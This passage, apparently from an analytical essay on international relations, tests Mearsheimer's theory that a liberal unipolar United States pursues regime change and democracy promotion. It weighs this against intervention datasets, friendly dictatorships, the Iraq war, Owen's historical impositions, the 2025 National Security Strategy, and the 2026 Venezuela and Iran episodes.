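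Pitts accepts that two interventions fit the description, Kosovo in 1999 and Libya in 2011, but even these fit only partly. The Kosovo war left Slobodan Milošević as president of Yugoslavia, because NATO stopped bombing once his forces agreed to leave the province. Libya fits better. The Security Council had authorised force to protect civilians, but within a month Barack Obama and the British and French leaders wrote that Gaddafi had to go, since they could not imagine him governing people he had tried to massacre. Mearsheimer's theory predicts this shift from defending rights to changing the regime.

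The places where the United States intervened offer another test of its motives. Mearsheimer argues that liberals see a potential battlefield everywhere, whereas realists would fight only in the few regions he considers vital, such as the Persian Gulf. Somalia, Liberia and Libya are outside those regions, and none of them threatened the United States at the time. Afghanistan is outside them too, but a realist could hardly object to attacking the base of a group that had just killed nearly three thousand people in America. The three African cases show that Washington acted for reasons other than power and security. But in Somalia, George H. W. Bush wanted to feed starving people, which a government can do without planning to make their country liberal.

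### Counting interventions

The Military Intervention Project at Tufts University has the longest list of American interventions. *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (Kushi and Toft, 2023) counts almost 400 since 1776, half of them between 1950 and 2019 and more than a quarter since the end of the Cold War. An article in Responsible Statecraft (2022) gives the exact total as 392. This is more than three a year after the Cold War, compared with roughly two and a half a year in the four decades before it ended. The United States therefore used its armed forces somewhat more often once it had no rival.

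The totals depend heavily on what counts. Kushi and Toft include threats, displays of force and covert operations as well as fighting, and they write a short history of each case. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, lists only about 65 percent as many cases, according to the Military Intervention Project's *MIP Research*. Kushi and Toft also have about twice as many American cases as an older dataset, Correlates of War's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, which covers threats, displays and uses of force short of war, but only when one state explicitly directs them at another.

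Kisangani and Pickering use a narrower definition in *International Military Intervention, 1989-2005*. They count only movements of regular troops or forces across a border, and find 447 by all states in those seventeen years. They would exclude a secret payment to rebels, which Kushi and Toft's list could include.

These datasets show how often the United States intervened, but a raw total cannot establish a crusade, because it counts a warship sent as a warning the same as the occupation of Iraq. A researcher would also need to know what Washington wanted from each target, and which governments it could have pressed but did not.

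### Friendly dictatorships

Saudi Arabia is the most obvious government on that second list. It is an absolute monarchy with no national elections, it depended on the United States for weapons and protection, and fifteen of the nineteen September 11 hijackers were its citizens. In February 2003 George W. Bush argued that "stable and free nations do not breed the ideologies of murder". By that reasoning, Saudi Arabia's lack of freedom was at least as dangerous as Iraq's, but Washington went on selling the Saudis weapons.

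Egypt received about 1.3 billion dollars a year in American military aid throughout the period. In 2005 Bush's secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, told an audience in Cairo that the United States had "pursued stability at the expense of democracy" in the Middle East for sixty years. Hosni Mubarak's government allowed somewhat freer elections that year, and candidates from the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, won about a fifth of the seats in parliament. A few weeks later the Islamist group Hamas won the Palestinian elections. Bush then put much less pressure on Mubarak.

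Obama urged Mubarak to begin a transition in February 2011, after huge crowds had filled central Cairo. In July 2013 the Egyptian army overthrew Mohamed Morsi, who had won the presidential election held after Mubarak's fall. American law requires the government to cut off most aid after a military coup against an elected government. The Obama administration declined to decide whether a coup had taken place, held back some weapons, and released them in 2015.

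The contrast between the American responses to Bahrain and Libya is even sharper, because they came in the same week. In March 2011 Bahrain's monarchy crushed mass protests with the help of Saudi troops. The United States, which keeps its Fifth Fleet in Bahrain, criticised the crackdown but did little else. In Libya, it began a bombing campaign. Gaddafi was threatening a far larger massacre, so the two cases are not equal, but the naval base gave Washington a strong reason not to risk pushing the king too far.

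Pitts adds Indonesia under Suharto, Uganda under Yoweri Museveni and Pakistan to the list of repressive governments that the United States supported. She also notes that Clinton did nothing to stop the genocide in Rwanda and acted late in Bosnia. She concludes that Mearsheimer mistakes what some liberals wanted for what the government did.

None of this is toleration by Cohen's definition, since Washington was arming these rulers. Vietnam comes closer. It was a communist one-party state that had defeated the United States in war, and by the 1990s it had lost its Soviet protector. Clinton lifted the trade embargo in 1994 and restored diplomatic relations in 1995 without requiring Vietnam to hold free elections. American officials hoped that trade would loosen one-party rule, but they didn't punish Vietnam for keeping it. Their motives included trade and the search for missing American soldiers,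 so they weren't acting purely on principle.

### China and eastern Europe

Two of the three policies that Mearsheimer cites as evidence, engagement with China and the eastward enlargement of NATO and the European Union, did not involve invasion.

Clinton described engagement with China in liberal terms. In March 2000, when he asked Congress to open American trade with China permanently, he said that by joining the World Trade Organization China was agreeing to import "one of democracy's most cherished values: economic freedom". A government concerned only with preserving its dominance would have had good reason to refuse to open trade. In 1992 Pentagon officials had drafted a secret strategy to prevent any new rival from emerging, and open trade helped China become one.

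But engagement also shows how much Washington would tolerate. In 1993 Clinton made China's normal access to the American market depend on its human rights record. A year later he dropped the condition, while admitting that China had not made enough progress. American companies had lobbied hard to have it dropped, and they lobbied hard again in 2000, which supports Pitts's view that business interests explain a good deal of the policy.

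Whatever else motivated it, the United States was trading with a dictatorship in the hope that it would change. If that is part of a crusade, then invading a dictatorship and trading with one both support the theory, and only complete indifference would count against it. Engagement is good evidence that American leaders thought their system suited everyone, but poor evidence that they could not tolerate a government that disagreed.

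NATO enlargement supports Mearsheimer more strongly because the entry terms changed once the Soviet threat disappeared. The alliance had accepted Portugal under Salazar's dictatorship, but in 1997 it invited Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic and left out Slovakia, partly because of how Vladimír Mečiar was governing. An alliance that wanted only territory and soldiers would not have considered how Slovakia was governed. The Clinton administration also called its national security strategy "Engagement and Enlargement", and by enlargement it meant expanding the democratic world as well as NATO.

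Mearsheimer argues that NATO enlargement cannot have been realist policy in disguise, since most realists opposed it. George Kennan, who had devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, called it a fateful error in 1997. Wohlforth, himself a realist, weakens this argument by asking why an unrivalled state would not extend its influence and lock in its gains while it could. Poland's membership served both that purpose and the liberal one, and Polish voters also wanted it.

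American support for the colour revolutions was less consistent. Washington had helped pay for election monitors and civic groups in Georgia, and in 2003 it did not try to save President Eduard Shevardnadze, an old friend of the United States, when protesters accused him of rigging an election. This counts against the view that it cared only about having friends in power. But in neighbouring Azerbaijan, Ilham Aliyev succeeded his father as president that autumn after an election that international observers condemned. Azerbaijan had large oil reserves and was the starting point of a pipeline that the United States strongly supported. Bush received Aliyev at the White House in 2006.

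### Why the United States invaded Iraq

Mearsheimer's remaining case is the Bush Doctrine, whose main result was the invasion of Iraq. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023), a survey of the scholarship, divides explanations of the war into two schools. The security school holds that after September 11 Bush feared that Saddam Hussein would give chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to terrorists. The hegemony school holds that he used the attacks as an opportunity to strengthen American dominance. Its members disagree about whether that dominance was an end in itself or a means of spreading liberal democracy, and only the second view supports Mearsheimer.

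Deudney and Ikenberry (2017), in *Realism, Liberalism and the Iraq War*, defend an explanation of the invasion that doesn't rely on liberalism. They point out that academic realists such as Mearsheimer mostly believe order comes from a balance of power among strong states. An older realist tradition holds that it comes from one state strong enough to enforce it, and that this state should remove challengers, protect the most valuable regions, and use force in ways that impress everyone else. Deudney and Ikenberry think the invasion closely followed this advice, even if it was carried out badly.

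They name Vice President Dick Cheney, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and Rumsfeld's deputy Paul Wolfowitz as the main architects. All three had spent the previous decade arguing for American primacy and had called for Saddam's overthrow. Saddam had invaded Kuwait in 1990 and threatened the friendly monarchies of a region with about two-thirds of the world's recoverable oil. By 2002 sanctions had left him weak enough to remove easily. Rumsfeld in particular also wanted to show off new weapons to other hostile states.

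In their account, democracy was one of many "rolling rationales", and the administration stressed it more as the occupation went wrong. They say democracy had never been important to American strategy in the Middle East. Fear of terrorists with nuclear or biological weapons made the plan urgent, and they call the invasion "doubly realist" because they regard this fear as realist too.

Patrick Porter, also a realist, thinks they blame liberalism too little. In *Iraq: A Liberal War After All*, Porter (2018) argues that plans to transform the Middle East were central from the beginning, rather than a face-saving story told after the invaders found no weapons. In its review of his book *Blunder*, the Modern War Institute at West Point adds that Wolfowitz does not fit the description of a realist.

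Both sides have a reputation to protect, since Ikenberry is the leading defender of liberal internationalism and the realists want to show that it leads to disaster. What the administration said before anyone knew how the war would turn out is therefore useful evidence. Mearsheimer cites Bush's second inaugural address, which he says reads as if Woodrow Wilson had written it. But Bush gave that speech in January 2005, after the search for weapons had failed, when Deudney and Ikenberry would expect him to use such language.

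Statements made before the invasion of Iraq are better evidence. The National Security Strategy of September 2002 declared that there was "a single sustainable model for national success: freedom, democracy, and free enterprise". Bush gave his speech about murderous ideologies a month before the invasion. Two former members of his administration also gave democracy a large role. George Tenet, who ran the CIA, doubted that Iraq's weapons were the principal cause of the war and mentioned "democratic transformation" among the real reasons. Scott McLellan, Bush's press secretary, wrote that removing the supposed danger was mainly a means of reshaping the Middle East as a region of peaceful democracies. Both men had reasons to distance themselves from a failed war, but no obvious reason to invent this motive.

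Deudney and Ikenberry can answer that a dominant state likes other countries to share its political system because this makes them easier to lead. They describe a democratic Iraq as a future pillar of American power in the region. Evidence that Bush wanted democracy in Iraq therefore does not refute them unless it shows that he would have wanted it even if a loyal dictator had been available.

Pitts objects instead that the talk of democracy was thin and half-hearted, and that nothing the Americans did during or after the invasion suggested they were serious about it. She mentions other possible benefits of the invasion, including oil supplies, profits for Cheney's associates and a rise in Bush's popularity.

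Mearsheimer has good answers to most of these alternatives. Iraq was not threatening oil supplies in 2002, and oil companies could have made plenty of money if Bush had improved relations with Baghdad instead. Bush was already very popular early that year, when preparations for war began. Mearsheimer attributes the lack of planning to overconfidence. Hamid Karzai had taken office in Kabul within weeks of the Taliban's defeat, and democracy had spread quickly through Eastern Europe, so the administration thought Iraq would also be easy.

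The lack of planning, then, fits both explanations, because people do not plan for what they think will be easy or for what they do not care about. The occupiers' later actions are more informative. In November 2003 they proposed choosing a transitional assembly through regional caucuses instead of a direct election, arguing that Iraq had no reliable list of voters. Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the country's most senior Shia cleric, demanded direct elections, and tens of thousands of Iraqis marched in his support in January 2004. Iraq voted a year later. The Americans evidently wanted an elected government in the end, but they also wanted some control over who would win.

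Liberals outside the administration also had a part in the war. Deudney and Ikenberry say that most liberal internationalists opposed it, and that those who supported it were mainly worried about weapons. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Porter objects that blaming a few neoconservatives (advocates of using American power to spread democracy) lets the war's liberal supporters escape responsibility. Among them he names Anne-Marie Slaughter, who proposed the concert of democracies with Ikenberry. He also notes that more Democrats in Congress voted for the war than for the Gulf War of 1991, and that only six senators consulted the classified intelligence report on Iraq before voting.

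Porter takes the senators' lack of curiosity as a sign that they already shared the assumptions behind the war, or thought it politically wise to support a popular president. The vote is weaker evidence for a liberal war, because most Democrats in Congress voted against the war and nearly all Republicans voted for it. Michael Walzer opposed the invasion, although Mearsheimer mentions him as one of three just war theorists who were more favourable to it than realists were.

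### What the documents could settle

The timing of the Iraq invasion is hard to explain by ideology or power alone. The United States was liberal and unrivalled throughout the 1990s, yet it left Saddam in office, even when it bombed Iraq for four days in 1998. Stieb thinks the invasion is virtually inconceivable without September 11, and few scholars disagree. The security school explains the timing well but the choice of target less well, since North Korea had a more advanced nuclear programme and Iran did more to support terrorist groups. Stieb suggests that hegemony explains why Bush chose Iraq and the attacks explain why he acted when he did.

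Scholars also disagree about when Bush decided to invade Iraq, which bears directly on Mearsheimer's claim. In the autumn of 2002 Bush asked the United Nations to send weapons inspectors back to Iraq. The historian Melvyn Leffler thinks Bush meant this as a real chance to avoid war and did not decide to invade until January 2003. If so, Bush was willing for a time to leave a disarmed dictator in power, and democracy cannot have been essential to him. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist, thinks the administration had committed itself to overthrowing Saddam by the end of 2001. Stieb agrees with Mazarr and notes that Bush had already argued that containment could not deal with Iraq. But an early decision fits a war for primacy just as well as a war for democracy.

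The most useful documents would be private records from before January 2003, when officials had no audience to persuade:

- Minutes of meetings about who should govern Iraq. If officials rejected a friendly general because he would not hold elections, the liberal explanation gains a great deal. If they were content with one, it loses a great deal.
- Records of what Bush would have accepted from Saddam, including whether full disarmament would have been enough.
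- State Department papers showing whether Colin Powell, the secretary of state, or his staff ever questioned the decision to invade.

In 1996 the CIA backed a plot by Iraqi officers to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The plot failed, but the CIA's support for it suggests that the Clinton administration would have settled for a more cooperative strongman.

New documents may still leave scholars divided. In 2016 the British inquiry into the Iraq war published papers including an October 2001 note in which Tony Blair told Bush that they needed "to deal with Saddam". Leffler reads them as showing that neither man was in a hurry to fight. Ahsan Butt reads them as proof that the two had agreed on regime change almost at once. He thinks the United States wanted to crush a weak enemy to restore its reputation for power. Butt (2019) rejects the spread of democracy as a satisfactory explanation, though he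 accepts that a firm answer will probably have to wait for the archives.

On the evidence so far, liberal beliefs probably made the war easier to choose without being the main reason for it. The political scientist Michael MacDonald, whose work Stieb discusses, argues that the administration expected Iraqis to adopt democracy more or less automatically once Saddam had gone. A government that believes this will underestimate the difficulty of an invasion. The belief could therefore have influenced the decision even if Cheney did not care about Iraqi voters.

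### How much selectivity the theory can allow

Wohlforth objects that human rights and democracy often predict very poorly where the United States intervenes. Mearsheimer can explain some of the gaps without weakening his theory. No sensible government invades China or Russia, and a crusading state can't fight everywhere at once. His definition refers to as many liberal democracies "as possible", which allows for these limits.

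Friendly dictatorships are a much bigger problem for Mearsheimer's argument. Egypt and Bahrain were weak and depended on American help, so Washington could have pressed them hard without sending soldiers. A state determined to spread liberal democracy would have started with countries like these. Mearsheimer might answer that the United States needed Egypt's cooperation and Bahrain's harbour, but he also holds that an unrivalled state is secure enough to ignore such considerations. If the United States needed the harbour badly enough to accept Bahrain's king, power politics still governed its choices after 1991, as Wohlforth says.

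Another test is whether the United States defended elected governments it disliked, as a crusader for democracy should. When Venezuelan officers briefly removed President Hugo Chávez in April 2002, the White House blamed his own government for the crisis. In 2004, during an armed rebellion in Haiti, American officials flew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide out of the country, ten years after American troops had restored him to power. He said they had forced him to leave, which they denied.

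If Mearsheimer's theory allows Washington to spare any dictator who is useful and abandon any elected leader who is not, it predicts nothing that a theory of ordinary power politics would not. It would still be useful if it claimed only that a liberal unipole, whatever its reasons for removing a government, will then try to put a liberal democracy in its place. The record from 1994 to 2011 supports this narrower claim, and a single case in which Washington removed a hostile regime and knowingly installed a dictator would count against it.

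If the narrower theory is right, an unrivalled power's friends are safer than Mearsheimer suggests, but Libya shows that their safety is limited. Gaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003, and the United States restored full diplomatic relations with him in 2006. Five years later, when he threatened to crush a revolt, the United States helped to overthrow him.

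## Would any dominant power have done the same?

After 1991 the United States usually tried to set up a democracy where it had removed a government. This supports Mearsheimer only if a dominant power with other beliefs would have behaved differently, and William Wohlforth doubts that it would. In the roundtable by Jervis and colleagues, he asks readers to imagine that the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. In this scenario, NATO disbands. Communists come to power in former American allies, which apply to join the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The United States loses a couple of its states and falls into a crisis in which many of its leaders wonder whether Soviet institutions might be the answer.

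In this story, people in nearly every region regard the Soviet system as the future, and local politicians want Moscow's help in adopting it. Wohlforth thinks the Soviet leaders would probably have started to intervene and might have gone too far. He has only swapped the winner and the loser of the Cold War, so a reader who finds the story plausible needs other evidence that liberalism played a special part in what the United States did.

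### What the American case leaves out

Wohlforth objects that *The Great Delusion* has the same flaw as a study that tries to show smoking causes a disease by examining only smokers. Mearsheimer finds features of liberalism that might lead a strong state to meddle, but he doesn't examine any other ideology as closely. Other scholars have traced the same impulse to revolutionary Marxism, fascism, theocracy and nationalism. Wohlforth considers American efforts after 1991 tame compared with much of what other states have done, and suggests that the world should perhaps be grateful that the only superpower was liberal.

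Mearsheimer's book also focuses on a period when the strongest state had no rival, so it cannot show that a state needs to be unrivalled to behave this way. Wohlforth's counterexample is France. In 1795 French revolutionary armies helped set up a new Dutch republic on the French model. In 1806 Napoleon, by then an emperor, made his brother Louis king of Holland. France had several strong enemies throughout these years, and it kept remaking its neighbours' institutions after it dropped its original republican ideas.

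Conservative monarchies did the same. Wohlforth quotes the historian Paul Schroeder as saying that Prince Metternich, Austria's leading minister after Napoleon's defeat, believed the ruler of every great power had a duty to supervise smaller states and prevent harmful changes inside them. In 1821 Austrian troops entered Naples and restored the absolute power of its king, who had accepted a constitution after a revolt the year before.

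### Owen's count of forcible impositions

Much of Wohlforth's evidence comes from John Owen, a political scientist at the University of Virginia. In *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions*, Owen (2002) identified 198 cases between 1555 and 2000 in which a state used force to promote particular political institutions in another state. He counts force used to maintain institutions as well as force used to build them, so using an army to rescue a friendly regime from a revolution qualifies. Removing a ruler while leaving his system in place doesn't seem to fit the definition. Sanctions, aid to opposition groups and conditions for joining an alliance fall outside it because they don't involve force.

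The cases fall into three clusters. The first came during the wars between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The second began with the French Revolution and continued through the revolutions and restorations of the following decades. The third came in the twentieth century, when communists, fascists and liberal democrats competed to govern the same countries. Between the clusters, states fought many wars but seldom used them to change how other countries were governed.

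States of several regime types carried out these interventions, and most promoted their own kind of institutions. They tended to intervene in strategically important countries that were already unstable, and states that intervened once tended to do so again.

Wohlforth reports a stronger finding from Owen's research, that a state's regime type does not correlate with its propensity to impose institutions. It is stronger because several kinds of state could impose their institutions even if one kind did so far more often. Comparing how often each kind did so would require counting the years in which it was strong enough to try. Liberal great powers were rare before the nineteenth century, so raw totals would probably make them look more restrained than they were.

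Owen found that impositions were most frequent when states felt insecure and when an ideological conflict divided people across many countries. He thinks the two conditions work together. An insecure great power needs more influence, so it looks for smaller states to bring onto its side. If the ideological conflict divides the people of such a state, one faction will already prefer the great power to its rival, and institutions that keep this faction in office will also keep the country loyal.

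After 1945, for example, Polish communists had little chance of winning a free election, so they depended on Moscow, which could therefore rely on them. In western Germany the United States had a similar interest in parties committed to liberal democracy, which had good reason to fear a Soviet victory. Each superpower could spread its beliefs and gain an ally at the same time. Robert Jervis, who introduced the roundtable, had written decades earlier that states may interfere in one another's politics to create an "ideological buffer zone".

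Owen allows that domestic causes alone may explain some impositions. His later book extends the research to more than 200 cases between 1510 and 2010. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics*, the book treats the struggle between secularists and Islamists in Muslim countries as a present-day conflict of the same kind.

### Security or rivalry?

Mearsheimer expects a liberal state to impose its institutions most when it is secure, because only a secure state can safely act on its beliefs. Owen and Wohlforth instead expect great powers to do this most when they are competing with one another. On their view, the practice should have declined after 1991, when the United States lost its only rival and communism lost most of its followers.

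Owen's article covers only nine years of unipolarity, too few to settle the question. Kushi and Toft's broader count rises slightly after the Cold War, which is weak evidence for Mearsheimer's view. The timing of the largest interventions supports Owen's view, since the United States invaded Afghanistan and Iraq after the attacks of September 11, 2001. However, it had also sent troops to Haiti in 1994, when it had little to fear from anyone.

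Those invasions also show that a state without a great-power rival can feel much less secure than Mearsheimer assumes. Americans did not feel safe in 2002, and their government was more willing to overthrow other governments than it had been when they felt safe.

The table sorts some well-known impositions by the ideology of the state responsible and by the number of great powers at the time.

| Ideology | Three or more great powers | Two great powers | One great power |
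|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal or republican | France in the Netherlands, 1795; United States in Haiti, 1915 | United States in Grenada, 1983 | United States in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq |
| Communist | Soviet Russia in Mongolia, 1921 | Soviet Union in Hungary, 1956 | No real case; Wohlforth's imagined Soviet victory |
| Monarchist | Austria in Naples, 1821 | No monarchy was a great power | No case |
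| Fascist | Germany and Italy in Spain, 1936–39 | No fascist state was a great power | No case |

When there were three or more great powers, states of every kind in the table imposed their institutions on others, so the practice isn't unique to liberal states. The only real example from a unipolar world is American, so there is no communist or fascist one to compare it with. The table also has the fault that Wohlforth finds in Mearsheimer's book. It includes only cases where a state imposed its institutions, so it cannot show how often each kind of state held back.

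### Mearsheimer's replies to Wohlforth

Mearsheimer answers that Owen's cases, Napoleonic France, and the Cold War superpowers all come from periods with more than one great power. Realists already expect great powers with rivals to meddle in weak countries, and he thinks these examples show little about a state without rivals. He also distinguishes ordinary meddling from liberal hegemony, which aims to make every state a liberal democracy.

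The first part of this reply is fair, but it leaves Mearsheimer with very little evidence, since he concedes to Jennifer Pitts that he has only one case and that more would help. The second part relies on an aim that the United States pursued selectively. If liberal hegemony differs from ordinary meddling because its aim covers every country, Washington's tolerance of the regimes in Egypt and Bahrain counts against the claim that the United States was pursuing liberal hegemony at all.

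Mearsheimer agrees with Wohlforth about the imagined Soviet victory, because he considers communism as universalistic as liberalism. He thinks nationalism and realism do not drive states to redesign other societies as those two ideologies do, so his main disagreement with Wohlforth is about a dominant power without a universalistic ideology.

A dominant power without a universalistic ideology might be no gentler than a liberal one. Imperial Japan annexed Korea in 1910 and ruled it for thirty-five years without trying to persuade Koreans that every nation should copy Japanese institutions. A nationalist unipole's indifference to how foreigners live might lead it to leave a distant dictatorship alone, but also to seize a neighbour's territory. Mearsheimer may be right that only universalistic ideologies lead to crusades, but his theory does not imply that a unipole without one would be safe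 for its neighbours.

Wohlforth is also puzzled that Mearsheimer, a leading realist, explains American policy by the ideas of American liberals. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer had argued that great powers seek more power because they can never be sure of one another's intentions. If new rivals were bound to appear, that theory seems to predict that an unrivalled United States would expand while it could.

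Mearsheimer's short answer is that expansion doesn't work, which is a good reason for a government to avoid it, but governments often attempt things that fail. His longer answer is that, under his realism, great powers try to dominate only their own region, whereas the United States after 1991 was not satisfied with dominating its own hemisphere. He also says that American officials made their disdain for realism clear at the time, and that if realism did explain the policy, it would be a deeply flawed theory, given the results. Explaining a mistake does not usually count against a theory, but Mearsheimer's realism assumes that great powers act rationally, so a long series of failures is more awkward for him than for most realists.

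### Layne: a crusade since 1898

Christopher Layne also doubts that unipolarity explains American behaviour, but he thinks liberalism explains more of it than Mearsheimer admits. He dates America's pursuit of liberal hegemony to 1898, when the United States went to war with Spain and annexed the Philippines. He treats the annexation as a first attempt to redesign a foreign society on liberal lines. Woodrow Wilson then promised to teach America's southern neighbours "to elect good men". According to Layne, Wilson took the United States into the First World War to change Germany's regime, because he believed only a democratic Germany would keep the peace.

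Layne's boldest claim is that American liberalism caused the Cold War. After losing some 27 million people in the Second World War, the Soviet Union wanted friendly governments on its western border. Washington insisted on free elections and open trade there, and took Soviet resistance as proof of aggression. In 1948 American officials adopted NSC 20/4, a secret policy paper that aimed to reduce Soviet power and fundamentally change how Russia's government behaved abroad. Layne believes they hoped to remove the Soviet regime itself, and notes that they had to give up this hope once the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons.

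That last point helps Mearsheimer, since a rival forced a liberal state to abandon regime change where it mattered most. Layne's theory can accommodate it, because he thinks that liberal beliefs stayed constant while American power limited how far the United States could act on them. Mearsheimer agrees that power sets the limits, but the two disagree about how large a lead a liberal state needs. Mearsheimer thinks it must be the only great power, while Layne thinks it was enough for the United States to be much stronger than the others.

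Mearsheimer replies that wealth is not the same as military power. The United States had the largest economy in the world from 1898 to 1941, but it deployed little military force except in 1917 and 1918. After the First World War it refused to join the League of Nations, brought its troops home from Europe, and stayed out of European wars until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. After the Second World War it at first had little interest in keeping an army in Europe, and in the 1950s President Eisenhower hoped to hand the defence of Western Europe back to the Europeans.

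This answer works well for Europe but less well for the Caribbean and Central America. American marines occupied Haiti from 1915 to 1934 and were in Nicaragua for most of the period from 1912 to 1933. This was long before the United States became the world's only superpower, but it had no serious rival nearby. Desch's comparison of Wilson's policies in Europe and Latin America also suggests that being unrivalled in one region may be enough to lead to such interventions.

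### The National Security Strategy of 2025

Layne doubted that a liberal United States could ever adopt a policy of restraint, but the second Trump administration announced something like one. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) accuses earlier leaders of seeking permanent American domination of the whole world. It promises peaceful relations with other countries "without imposing on them democratic or other social change" that differs widely from their traditions. In the Middle East, it calls for ending the "hectoring" of the Gulf monarchies about their form of government and accepting the region's leaders and nations as they are.

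The White House gives practical reasons, complaining of "forever wars" and fruitless nation-building, but it also appeals to principle. Citing the Declaration of Independence, it argues that all nations are entitled to a "separate and equal station", just as all human beings have equal natural rights. Mearsheimer blames the belief in universal rights for regime change, but here an American government uses that belief to justify a presumption against intervention.

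The presumption against intervention has large exceptions. The White House says that a country with so many interests cannot rigidly adhere to non-intervention, and sets only a "high bar" for departing from it. It also announces a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the nineteenth-century American warning to European powers to stay out of the Americas. Under the corollary, Washington will stop competitors from outside the Western Hemisphere from placing forces or owning strategic assets there, and will reward political parties and movements in the region that share its aims.

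Europe is the strangest exception. The strategy praises the growth of "patriotic European parties" and includes among its aims "cultivating resistance to Europe's current trajectory within European nations". It justifies this by accusing European governments of censorship and suppressing their opponents. The administration proposed to influence the domestic politics of democracies even though it would no longer lecture Saudi Arabia about elections. Its stated reason is that the United States should hold countries to its principles if they claim to share them.

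Chatham House's *Trump's new national security strategy* (2025) objects that the United States plans to support ethno-nationalist movements in Europe while treating autocrats gently. *The National Security Strategy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, predicts that "despots will get no U.S. pressure" as long as they can work with the United States. It adds that Ronald Reagan's government also worked with unpleasant regimes, but to defeat communism, whereas Trump's goal is prosperity.

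Such documents are an uncertain guide to what a government will do. CNAS's *The 2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) warns that they often impose a theory on a president's impulses after the fact. A scholar at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) thought the 2025 strategy was as likely to be forgotten as to become a foundation for later policy. Within about three months of its publication, the United States had seized the president of one hostile government and gone to war with another.

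### Venezuela

American forces bombed targets in Venezuela and captured Nicolás Maduro on January 3, 2026. Two days later his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over on the orders of the supreme court, as Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026) recounts. The United States accepted her. She concentrated on reforms to attract investment, and told the United Nations in September that there would be elections, but gave no date.

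Before the raid, an expert at the Atlantic Council wrote that success in Venezuela meant bringing in a democratic government. Eight months after the raid, Washington considered the country not ready to vote, according to Rey Maté (2026), in *Sin elecciones a la vista*. The White House continued to support Rodríguez. The Rio Times' *Venezuela’s Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (2026) cites a New Yorker profile in which Jon Lee Anderson says that "everyone knows" the Americans in Caracas are running the country. Anderson also reports polls in which the opposition leader María Corina Machado would beat Rodríguez by at least thirty per cent. Rodríguez's talks with the opposition excluded Machado.

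On October 27, two days after Machado returned from exile, the State Department set out steps towards an election (Diario Las Américas, *Transición política en Venezuela es parte de un acuerdo bipartidista en EEUU*, 2026). Venezuela would appoint a new supreme court by mid-December and a new electoral council soon afterwards. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, and the constitution would require an election within six months, probably by July 2027. The department later deleted the statement from X, and Rodríguez answered that Venezuelans would make such decisions themselves. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Washington wanted a new court, electoral council and election, and "a new system of government".

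The delay alone does not show that Washington was indifferent to democracy. An election in July 2027 would come eighteen months after Maduro's capture, and Iraq waited almost two years for one after the 2003 invasion. But in Iraq the Americans dissolved the ruling party and the army, while in Venezuela they kept Maduro's deputy in office and left his system largely in place. By late November 2026 the United States had replaced a hostile ruler with a cooperative one but, on Owen's definition, had not yet imposed any institutions on Venezuela.

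A free election in Venezuela in 2027 would support the idea that a liberal state tries to install a democracy after removing a government, whatever its motive for removing it. If Rodríguez stays in power with American support and no free election, Venezuela will be the first clear exception since the Cold War.

### Iran

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran around the end of February 2026, seemingly with different aims. Israel openly wanted to replace the Islamic Republic with a more pro-Western government. CBS News' *Trump's goals for the Iran war and what he's saying now* describes how Trump's stated aims changed between the start of the war and June. On June 16 he said he had "never cared about regime change", but that Iran had undergone it anyway because the first group of leaders was dead, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump claims no regime change goal in Iran*.

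In November Trump told the New York Post that toppling Iran's regime was "probably doable" but had never been a criterion for him. World Israel News' *Trump* (2026) quotes him as saying that his main goal was always to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. But Jagran's *सत्ता परिवर्तन नहीं, तो जीत नहीं?*, relaying The Times of Israel the same month, reports that he told an interviewer it would absolutely be a defeat for him if Iran's present leaders were still in power when his term ended.

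Trump's statements leave it unclear whether he wanted the regime gone. He probably didn't go to war to make Iran a liberal democracy, since the aim he stressed most consistently was to prevent a nuclear bomb. In late November Mojtaba Khamenei was Iran's supreme leader, and Iranians don't directly elect anyone to that office. Stephen's *Trump says Iran regime change ‘probably doable’, but what is his endgame?* described the conflict as unresolved after nearly nine months.

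Realists can explain both cases without mentioning liberalism. Mearsheimer predicts that a great power will try to dominate its own hemisphere, and he counts the Persian Gulf among the few other regions where the United States should be willing to fight. His theory does not require him to approve of either operation. Wohlforth can say that a dominant power went on interfering after its leaders stopped talking about democracy, as he would expect if power mattered more than beliefs. For a liberal such as Ikenberry, it matters more that Washington had given up the rules and partnerships that made its power tolerable to others.

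On either realist account, a strong state's indifference to how other countries are governed gives them little protection. Saudi Arabia benefited from that indifference because it was friendly. Venezuela and Iran were unfriendly, and the White House did not need liberal reasons to attack them.

### Is the United States still unrivalled?

Scholars disagree about whether the United States still had no rival in 2025 and 2026, which makes the events of those years a weaker test of Mearsheimer's theory. He dates the end of unipolarity to about 2016. If he is right, his prediction about liberal unipoles no longer applies, and American policy largely fits what he expects of a great power with rivals.

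Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, dispute that unipolarity has ended. In a 2023 Foreign Affairs article, "The Myth of Multipolarity", they accepted that China had narrowed the gap with the United States but argued that it remained mainly a regional military power, and that no third country came close to either. They called this "partial unipolarity".

The White House's own description partly supports each side. It calls the United States the world's most powerful military state and China its economic "near-peer", and commits Washington to maintaining a balance of power while rejecting global domination for itself. Much depends on whether economic or military strength matters more. Mearsheimer stressed military power when he denied that the United States was a unipole in 1945, so one might expect him to consider China's shorter military reach important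 here too.

If Brooks and Wohlforth are right, a liberal unipole has twice elected a president who rejects the mission that Mearsheimer's theory says such a state will almost always pursue. That is a serious problem for the theory. Mearsheimer could reply that Americans learned from failure in Iraq and Afghanistan to stop, as he hoped they would, and the White House's complaints about nation-building give this reply some support. He could also deny that the present administration is liberal. A contributor to the LSE USAPP blog (2025) calls its strategy a clear statement of nativism and illiberalism.

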